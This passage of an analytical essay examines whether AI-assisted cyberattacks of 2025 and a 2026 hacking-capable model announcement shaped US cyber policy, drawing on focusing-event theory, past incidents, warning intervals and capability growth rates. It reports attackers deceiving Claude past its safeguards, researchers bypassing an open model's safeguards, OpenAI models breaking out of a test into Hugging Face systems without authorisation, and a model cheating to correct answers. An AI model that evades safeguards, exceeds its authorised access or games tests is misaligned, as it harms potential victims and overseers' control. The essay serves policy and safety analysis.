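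Other writing from the time suggests that the attacks were no longer getting much attention. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned of what would happen "when (not if) an AI-based cyber threat arrives", giving the example of the public release of a model that finds and exploits zero-days at scale. According to a summary on the website Demystify, *The New York Times* had reported that officials feared the political consequences of a devastating future AI-enabled attack. Even Anthropic did not mention its two 2025 cases when it announced Glasswing, though they would have supported its argument.

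### Was policy already moving?

The White House presented the order as the next step in a long programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 among the order's forerunners. In the strategy, the administration had called for the government and companies to work together on cybersecurity. Officials had an obvious motive to stress continuity, since otherwise they would have had to admit that they had changed their minds about overseeing AI.

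The US government had started testing AI models before April. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing Claude models in 2025, and by May 2026 it had nominally carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models. But its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Frazier and Rozenshtein cite as a precedent for the order, date from 5 May, so they may have been part of the response to Mythos.

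Trump's order also departed from the earlier approach by letting the NSA, not CAISI, decide which models to cover. That choice makes more sense if officials saw Mythos as something like a weapon than if they were extending an existing testing programme.

Looking at each measure separately helps, because the three explanations do not fit them all equally well.

| Measure | Roots before April 2026 | Fit with the 2025 attacks | Fit with Mythos |
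|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The cyber strategy's call for joint work with companies | Weak: the spies mostly used familiar tools | Strong: Mythos had found thousands of unpatched flaws |
| AI security tools for hospitals, banks and utilities | The AI Action Plan's instructions on critical infrastructure | Moderate: the extortionist's victims included healthcare providers and a financial institution | Strong: agencies could offer access to the most capable models |
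| Early government access to new models | CAISI's voluntary tests | Moderate: Anthropic had used the espionage case to argue for government testing | Strong: the NSA selects models for their hacking ability |
| Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hackers | Existing computer crime laws | Strong: people had directed AI to break into organisations | Weak: nobody had committed a crime with it |
| Restriction on foreign users of Fable 5 | No earlier use of this power on a commercial AI model | Moderate: foreign attackers had got past Claude's safeguards | Strong: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model |

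A measure can fit an event without having been caused by it. The prosecution clause, for example, would make sense in any order about AI and hacking, even if its drafters had never read about the 2025 attacks. But Mythos fits the measures that were new, and existing policy best explains why most of them were defensive and voluntary. The attacks probably contributed a little to these measures, but nobody has produced direct evidence that they did more.

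### What would settle the question?

Several kinds of evidence would separate the explanations, most of it inside the government:

- Drafts from before 7 April. If officials were already writing rules for early access to models in January or February, Mythos only sped them up. If the drafts also cited the espionage case, the attacks mattered more than they now appear to.
- The briefings that Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross received in April. These might show whether anyone used the 2025 attacks to judge if Anthropic's claims about Mythos were credible.
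- Records of classified tests. Officials who believed in the danger only after their own agencies had tested the model would not have needed the attacks to persuade them.
- Comparisons with other governments. If countries that had paid little attention to the 2025 attacks reacted to Mythos as strongly as the United States did, that would count against the idea that the attacks had prepared the way.

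Interviews would help too, but officials may misremember why they acted. By the summer of 2026 they had heard about many more AI-driven attacks, and they could easily confuse these with what they knew in April.

### Why a test result might alarm officials more than an attack

Attackers in the 2025 campaigns did limited harm with models that anyone could buy, and readers could conclude that the espionage campaign was a problem only for about 30 organisations. The Mythos tests harmed nobody, but they pointed to flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including software that governments themselves depend on.

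The Mythos announcement also left officials with more to do than the espionage disclosure. By the time Anthropic disclosed the espionage case, it had banned the accounts and told affected organisations. When it announced Mythos, nobody had yet decided who should have the model, who should fix thousands of flaws, or how to prepare for similar models from other developers. Some of those decisions would be hard to reverse once such models were widely available.

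Officials could also test Mythos for themselves. AISI ran it on its own systems and published the results within weeks. But nobody outside Anthropic has published an independent analysis of the logs from the 2025 attacks, so people could argue indefinitely about how much of the work the AI did.

A test is much worse evidence about what attackers will do, because it does not show whether criminals will get the model, whether they will find it worth the money, or how well it will work against active defenders. The attacks had already shown that spies and criminals would use AI if they could, and that fairly ordinary models were good enough to steal sensitive data.

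This difference affected which models the government's strictest measure covered. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most capable models, but not the weaker ones that all the attackers Anthropic described in September 2026 had used.

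## What makes a cyber incident change policy?

Some very damaging cyberattacks have led to little new policy, while less damaging ones have led to new laws within a year. Political scientists have found that responses to oil spills, epidemics and school shootings are similarly uneven. They often attribute this less to the amount of damage than to how visible it was and whether anyone already had a remedy to offer.

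### Focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem. He described policymaking as three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners work out remedies, sometimes long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the public mood. A window for new policy opens when all three come together.

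A focusing event directly affects only the problem stream. For policy to change, organised groups still need a remedy, and officials have to be receptive. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out, technically feasible and easy to carry out.

Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed Kingdon's idea in 1997 so that researchers could test it. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm, mainly to a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

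*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews what researchers have learned since. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom change policy, because the subject is divisive and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution. Even a new law doesn't show that anyone has learned much, since many such laws just give existing programmes more money. The chance to change policy also passes quickly, usually when the public and the press lose interest.

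An event can meet Birkland's definition without hurting anyone. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shook Americans' confidence in their scientific lead. The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was another such event.

### Why a near miss can be reassuring

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguished the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. A PreventionWeb article by near-miss researchers similarly suggests that a near miss changes how dangerous an event seems but barely changes people's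 estimate of its likelihood.

The two researchers later studied how people interpret near misses with Matthew Cronin, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015) drew attention to their results in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next hazard and took more risks. Seeing a similar event as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect and encouraged people to take precautions.

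The espionage case allows both interpretations. Anthropic caught the spies, which could mean the safeguards worked. But the spies had already stolen data, and Anthropic could catch them only because they had used its model.

The 2026 intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, where Claude failed to guess a password that might have led to the industrial controls, was closer to a true near miss. The utility's managers could take this as proof that their passwords were good enough, or they could ask what would have happened if Claude had guessed one. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the espionage case by the think tank IAPS, took the more cautious view. It argued that important targets should close ordinary gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, because the AI had exploited them in that case.

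### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet, then mainly a research network. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but the report found that a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

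Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded the first computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT gave people somewhere to report an attack and get help. There had been no such place before, and GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) listed the lack of a central point for security among the reasons the worm had spread.

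The worm seems to have caused this response more directly than either of the later attacks caused theirs. DARPA could pay for a small team without waiting for Congress, and the computer scientists who wanted one had just spent two days fighting the worm. A House subcommittee may already have been asking about network security, since GAO dated the congressional request for its report to 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm, but that date may be a misprint.

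CERT was better suited to responding to attacks than to preventing them. Eight months after the worm, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that security had improved at many sites but the network as a whole remained vulnerable.

### SolarWinds, 2020

The SolarWinds intrusion was spying and interrupted no public service. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service carried it out in 2019 and 2020, according to *Who is in charge of cyber incidence response in the homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College. The spies hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, so customers installed it themselves. About 18,000 customers received the code, and the spies then broke into a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered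 the operation in December 2020.

President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021. MeriTalk's *Colonial Pipeline hack rockets ransomware to top of US security agenda* reported that the White House justified the order by citing the hacks of SolarWinds, Microsoft's Exchange email software, and Colonial Pipeline. *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*, an article on Georgetown Law's website, treats the order as a response to the Colonial Pipeline attack.

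The Colonial Pipeline attack probably affected the publicity for Biden's executive order on cybersecurity more than its contents. Colonial had shut its pipeline only five days before Biden signed, which gave officials time to add a reference to the attack but hardly enough to draft the whole order. Much of the text concerns federal networks and the software that agencies buy, which the SolarWinds hack had shown to be weak.

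### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

On 7 May 2021 a Russian ransomware gang called DarkSide forced Colonial Pipeline to stop deliveries. Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) reported that the pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The six-day shutdown caused petrol shortages and an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington, DC. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom.

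The hackers compromised Colonial's billing systems but never reached the equipment that controlled the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts this with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which was technically more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The petrol queues that followed the Colonial shutdown got more attention, and they were in the country whose government had to respond.

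The attack's clearest effect was on pipeline regulation. The Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidance, ordered operators to improve their security. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Offshore Technology described the law as a response to Colonial.

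But the push for the reporting law began before the Colonial attack. E&E News' *How the Colonial pipeline hack galvanized a nation at risk* reported that momentum for cyber policy had been building for a couple of years, and that the attack probably cemented the law's passage. NCJA's *Banner year in attacks prompts bipartisan focus on cybersecurity* also described the attack as intensifying an existing effort. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency, argued for incident reporting too, saying that without it the government was "completely blind to what is happening" (The Week's *Colonial pipeline attack increases bipartisan urgency to reform cyberattack reporting laws*).

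Russia's invasion of Ukraine, weeks before Congress passed the law, was another reason to act. Wales called Colonial a "galvanizing event for the country", but The Hill's *Colonial Pipeline was cyber wake-up call; Ukraine war is escalator* also reported that companies had become more willing to engage with the agency since the war began.

Two years after the attack, experts told Axios they were still unsure why this incident had changed so much. Kingdon's theory is a reasonable explanation. Supporters of mandatory reporting already had proposals, the new administration wanted to act on cybersecurity, and millions of people could see the harm. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told E&E News that after years of warnings, "now it's directly affecting your pocketbook and your tank".

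### How the 2025 campaigns compare

| | Morris worm | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline | The 2025 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known victims | Research centres | Federal agencies and companies | A fuel company and its customers | None named |
| Disrupted service | Research computing, for about two days at most sites | None | Fuel deliveries, for six days | None reported |
| Kind of wrongdoing | New to most people | Spying, by an unusual route | Ransomware, already common | Extortion and spying |
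| Culprit | A graduate student | Russian intelligence | A Russian criminal gang | A criminal, and a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state |
| Who revealed it | The victims | A security company that was also a victim | The victim | The maker of the AI model |

People were responsible for all four incidents, so a human culprit does not prevent a strong response, but it can affect which response officials choose. At the December 2025 hearing, several members of Congress treated the espionage case as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. Those restrictions would do nothing to stop a criminal using an American model.

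An incident can also change policy when the crime is a familiar one, as ransomware was before the Colonial Pipeline attack. It can do so without disrupting anything, as SolarWinds did. But the SolarWinds victims included federal agencies, which the president could order to improve their security. Anthropic said the US government was not among the organisations the Chinese group breached.

The lack of victims' names probably mattered more. Hospitals and emergency services were among the extortionist's victims, but legislators could not tell whether any were in their districts. No victim testified at the hearing. Without names, the public also could not follow what happened to the people whose records the extortionist stole.

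Disclosure by the product's maker revealed the AI's part in the attacks, which victims might never have discovered, but it also gave critics a reason to question the company's motives. The timing weakened the espionage case in Birkland's terms, because Anthropic told the authorities well before it told the public. The campaign was over by the time of the public announcement, so people learned of the danger and its apparent end on the same day.

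Policymakers also had no single remedy ready to adopt. IAPS recommended better testing of models, early access to AI tools for defenders, and the renewal of existing programmes, including the 2015 law on sharing threat information. Members of Congress added chip controls, staffing and protection against quantum computers. DeLeo and colleagues describe a stronger version of this pattern after school shootings, when many people attach their own solution to the same event.

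Three precedents are too few to establish which differences mattered most, and people remember these three partly because policy followed. A fairer test would include attacks that led to no policy change. NCJA noted that some attacks before Colonial had done more damage, which at least suggests that damage is a poor predictor of policy change.

### Can misuse warn of misalignment?

The comparison so far has been about warnings of more cyberattacks. Some writers also ask whether a case like the espionage campaign can warn people about an AI that breaks into computers for its own purposes.

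Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly involve a system much weaker than superintelligence, so people may respond only to the weaker system. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, similarly requires an adequate warning to show an AI that is both very capable and clearly misaligned. The espionage campaign provided some evidence of capability but very little of misalignment, because Claude was working towards its users' goals and asked for their approval before major steps.

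The opposing argument is that the espionage campaign demonstrated skills an AI might need to escape its developer's control. Claude found weak machines, collected passwords, moved between networks and kept track of its progress, and Anthropic reported that it could resume work across sessions lasting several days. Someone who doubted that an AI could break out of a laboratory and survive elsewhere should therefore be somewhat less confident, regardless of who gave the orders.

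Writers who worry about misalignment do sometimes use evidence about hacking in this way. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) recommends a Fox News segment in which MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, connected Mythos to broader concerns about advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's own list of existing warning signs includes an OpenAI model that won a security challenge by hacking. They seem to accept that hacking skill is relevant, but doubt that the public will draw the right conclusion from misuse.

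The chance that an AI acting on its own carries out a damaging intrusion is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Misuse is mainly evidence about the second number, which limits what the argument from skills can establish. Suppose the 2025 cases persuaded someone to raise that number from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Their estimate of the overall risk would rise tenfold, even if they had learned nothing about whether AIs would try. But someone who thinks an AI would never try would still put the risk at zero. The same evidence can therefore reasonably alarm people who already take misalignment seriously and leave others unmoved.

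The skills also do not transfer completely. People did some of the work in the espionage campaign, such as building the framework and catching false findings. An AI acting alone would have to do that work itself or manage without it.

Later evidence weakened this objection. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test and into Hugging Face's systems, using intrusion skills in a way their developer had not authorised. That makes the incident much better evidence about misalignment than either of the 2025 campaigns, although it does not show that the models wanted power or freedom, because they were still pursuing the objective they had been given.

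The campaigns offer a modest lesson about alignment. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and attackers still got it to do harmful work. A company that cannot reliably prevent this has some reason to doubt its control over subtler behaviour. But the attackers had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and an honest human specialist might have believed the same story.

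Politicians may not need a close logical connection between an incident and their response to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the September 11 attacks the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in government had prepared for it. This is close to Kingdon's theory, and it suggests that the state of the policy stream could matter more than whether the incident involved misuse or misalignment.

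### Do repeated warnings add up or wear off?

Yudkowsky and Soares also fear that small warnings make people harder to alarm. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the book's supplement, they recall Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that one of the company's AI models was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm too early, and that others correctly dismiss it. In their view, by the time the technology improves and the concern becomes more reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

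*Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a related problem, frog-boiling, in which attacks get worse gradually and there may never be a moment when everyone notices. Another cyberattack would surprise few people, since experts and films have predicted them for years. According to the post, people would probably blame the hostile state behind an attack or demand more AI for defence, so they would direct little anger at AI developers.

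Research on disasters gives some support to the opposite view. DeLeo and colleagues cite evidence that windows for new policy tend to open as people accumulate experience of a problem, rather than after single events. Biden's 2021 order fits this pattern, because the White House cited three incidents from about five months. Even *Warning shots for AI existential risk* allows that effective control of AI might come through many steps and imperfect policies, without a single decisive shock.

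The Lemoine effect does not fit the 2025 disclosures well. It depends on the first alarm being wrong at the time, but the attacks of 2026 largely confirmed Anthropic's prediction that such campaigns would become more common. This gave critics who had dismissed the espionage report as marketing a reason to take the next report more seriously. Frog-boiling is harder to rule out because it does not require a false alarm. Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between felt and calculated risk implies that someone could accept that AI-driven attacks are becoming more common and still feel less threatened each time one passes without affecting them.

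In 2026, the Mexican and FortiGate breaches produced no visible change at the White House, but the FBI issued public notices about a single AI hacking tool in November and December. One plausible explanation is that warnings add up for investigators, who record intrusions as part of their job and compare each with the last, while most legislators hear about a few of them in the news.

In this respect AI-driven hacking may be more like an emerging disease than an oil spill. DeLeo and colleagues write that officials usually learn about epidemics from indicators, such as case counts, and only occasionally from one dramatic event. When the counts rise fast enough, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can force an issue onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster would.

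Nobody publishes comparable counts for AI-driven attacks. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers only its own users, and investigators may not know which attacks were AI-driven. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* noted that nobody had yet confirmed whether AI was involved.

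## How much time did the reports give?

After the espionage report, defenders had somewhere between five and ten months before the kind of hacking ability Anthropic had warned about could no longer be contained. This period is the warning interval, the time between a credible public warning and the end of containment. The estimate is broad because containment weakened in stages. First one company had a much stronger model, then paying customers could use models of that kind, and finally anyone could download one.

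### When did the time run out?

The start of the warning period is easier to date than the end. Anthropic published the extortion report on 27 August 2025 and the espionage report on 13 November. The November date is the better starting point for governments, since legislators showed little sign that they had noticed the first report, but a security team that took the August report seriously had 78 more days.

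The warning period ended, at the earliest, when a much stronger model first existed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 145 days after the espionage report. It had already tested the model by then, so the period by this measure was somewhat less than 145 days. But Anthropic still controlled who could use the model.

The warning period could also be counted as ending when such models went on general sale. By 12 June, 211 days after the espionage report, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' AI testers, counted four publicly released closed models that had taken over the simulated company network that Mythos was the first to take over. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot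 do. General sale therefore made these hacking abilities available only to attackers who could get past the safeguards.

Containment ends most clearly when people can download a comparable model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, for two weeks of safety work. The open release would therefore come on about 28 August, 288 days after the espionage report and a year and a day after the extortion report.

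| Event | Date | Days after the extortion report | Days after the espionage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 223 | 145 |
| Trump signs the executive order on AI and cybersecurity | 2 June 2026 | 279 | 201 |
| Fable 5 is on general sale | By 12 June 2026 | 289 | 211 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August 2026 | 366 | 288 |

The table includes the executive order to show how late the main American response came. Trump signed it 56 days after the Mythos announcement and 87 days before the open release. The order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which opened in mid-July, about six weeks before the release.

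These dates apply if people feared something like Mythos. If they feared a repeat of the espionage campaign, the interval was shorter, arguably zero, because any group with a similar framework and access to Claude could have tried the same thing the next day. Free tools were enough for the attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026, about 230 days after the espionage report. CyberScoop reported that the attackers used open-source models, although *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says investigators could not determine which model it was.

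### The weeks before publication

Anthropic identified the extortion campaign in June 2025, 58 to 87 days before publishing a report on it. It detected the espionage campaign in mid-September and disclosed it about 59 days later. The investigation took ten of those days, leaving about seven weeks before disclosure.

If Anthropic had published the espionage report as soon as its investigation ended, the public would have had about 194 days before Mythos, a third more than the 145 it had. Some of the delay may have been useful, because victims need time to remove intruders and attackers can learn from a public announcement what investigators know. Anthropic also notified the authorities and some affected organisations during the investigation, so the people in most immediate danger did not have to wait for the November report, but other potential targets did.

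### How fast was the capability growing?

Anthropic wrote in the espionage announcement that evaluations showed cyber capabilities "doubling in six months". If that rate had stayed constant, the growth over any period would be:

growth factor = 2^(days elapsed ÷ days needed to double)

Doubling every six months, or about 183 days, gives growth by a factor of 2^(145 ÷ 183), or about 1.7, over the 145 days to Mythos, and about 2.1 over the 201 days to the executive order.

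Anthropic's announcement did not name the evaluations, so it is unclear what had become 1.7 times greater. If it was the percentage of test problems a model solves, the trend could not last long, since a model that solves 60 per cent of them cannot double its score. If it was the length of the tasks a model can complete, the doubling could continue for years.

Most published doubling times are based on task length. Researchers collect hacking tasks and measure or estimate how long each would take a human expert. They run a model on the tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it would succeed a chosen percentage of the time, usually 50% or 80%. The researchers repeat this for successive leading models and fit a curve to their time horizons by release date.

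For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, because without the limit recent models succeeded too often to measure.

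In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, while Anthropic put it at six. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported roughly five months, from work first shared in June 2025. A later study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

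| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth by Mythos (145 days) | Growth by the executive order (201 days) | Growth by GLM-5.3's open release (288 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Peters | 5 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

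Replacing Anthropic's rate with AISI's later one therefore raises growth before Mythos only from 1.7 to 2.0. AISI also tested how much its estimate depended on any single model. Leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put growth before Mythos between 1.9 and 2.2.

The bigger problem is that the newest models did better than the trends predicted. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both of its trends. Doubling Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives about half an hour, but Mythos completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. With so few long tasks, AISI could not say how far ahead Mythos was, or whether progress had permanently sped up. Anyone who used the published rates in November 2025 to plan for April 2026 would have prepared for a much weaker model.

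The estimates also agree better on the rate of growth than on what models could do at a given time. In June 2025 Peters estimated the best models' horizon at six minutes, for a 50 per cent chance of success. Lyptus Research estimated it at about three hours for two models from February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 5.7 months, it would have grown from six minutes to only about 16 in those eight months. Most of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Peters gave models one attempt at each task, whereas Lyptus Research let them process two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

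None of these figures measures danger directly, and a model that can do tasks twice as long won't necessarily cause twice the harm. A small improvement can matter a great deal if it lets a model complete an attack, as Mythos's modest lead did on AISI's simulated company network.

### How far behind were open-weight models?

For most defenders, the doubling time matters less than the lag between a closed model first reaching some level of hacking skill and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders and puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

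AISI calculated the lag by finding the closed model that an open one most resembled and comparing their release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but on long attacks against simulated networks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

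AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the jump Mythos had made. Anyone who still applied the 2025 lag to Mythos would have expected an open equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. By at least one measure, it arrived in late August, almost six weeks before that period began.

That measure was the ability to write exploits. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos "have now arrived". The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of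 the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are dangerous, but government testers had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

Other tests suggest a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, combined scores from several tests and found that GLM-5.3 performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

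The security firm Irregular published the most realistic test in late October. It used 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which GLM-5.3 had to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

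Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 showed it about eight months after the first closed model did.

The results differ because the tests measure different skills. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos at writing an exploit for a given flaw, but it was further behind at carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. The espionage campaign depended on carrying out full intrusions, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to when attackers could repeat it with an open model alone. The shorter estimates matter more for attacks on unpatched software.

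In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised much of the original code, which helped it in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker looking for a real flaw usually has no clean version of the code for comparison, so the test probably overstates how useful the model would be. But Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily mean the lag is longer than the scores suggest.

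GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary laptop, but attackers can rent a server. Open models may also be cheaper for them. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was less capable.

Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start than Z.ai did. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Z.ai spent two weeks evaluating GLM-5.3 with selected security partners before releasing it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

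### Did defenders use the time?

The Mythos announcement came near the middle of the interval, 145 days after it began and about 143 days before GLM-5.3's open release. Most of the large publicly known defensive projects, including Project Glasswing and the government's clearinghouse, began in the second half. In the first half, Anthropic improved its detection and Congress held a hearing, but there is little public evidence that organisations patched their systems faster.

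Owners had enough time to fix flaws they already knew about. Verizon reported a median repair time of 32 days for devices at the edge of a network, so 145 days was more than four times as long as the typical repair took. But a longer warning would probably have done little about the many flaws that owners had left open for other reasons, such as a lack of staff or old equipment they were afraid to change.

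Attackers were already typically exploiting flaws about a week before patches came out, so even instant patching would have been too late. The security company Mandiant found that the median time to exploit a flaw had fallen to about minus seven days, according to CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which summarises the same research, adds that once one group of criminals had broken in, it passed its access to another in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant's data come from investigations in 2025, so they show defenders' position when the warnings arrived, not how they responded.

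AI then made the backlog worse, at least at first, because someone has to write, test and install a fix for each of the thousands of flaws that Glasswing's partners found. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good" at creating patches as at exploiting bugs. Smaller organisations also lost some help in deciding what to fix first when the US standards agency NIST stopped adding severity scores and other details to most newly listed flaws, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026). Cynet sells security products, so it has an interest in making defenders' problems sound urgent.

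A patch can also help attackers. They can compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw the developer fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI agents for this. CSIS wrote that attackers now begin scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its announcement, often before security teams have finished reading about it. Each fix therefore starts its own, much shorter warning period.

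Installing updates quickly carries its own risk, because a faulty update can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) covered failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected that attack to the outages.

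Only the NSA outage has a reported link to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In October, developers had issued urgent fixes for PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, after AI helped find serious weaknesses in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, including at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for.

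Grantham-Philips and colleagues also reported that a startup called Calif had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, and that American officials urged organisations on 17 November to install the fix. More than two months after GLM-5.3's release, defenders were still finding and fixing serious flaws in basic software, and anyone who could run that model could look for the same kinds of flaw.

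Besides patching, organisations could limit what each account can do, separate systems from one another and watch for unusual behaviour. These measures help build the kind of network that CSIS recommends, where one failure does not expose everything. They are well suited to the 2025 campaigns, because in both Claude used stolen passwords to move between machines. Organisations could have started on them the day they read either report, without waiting for anyone to find or fix a new flaw. Nobody has published figures on how many did.
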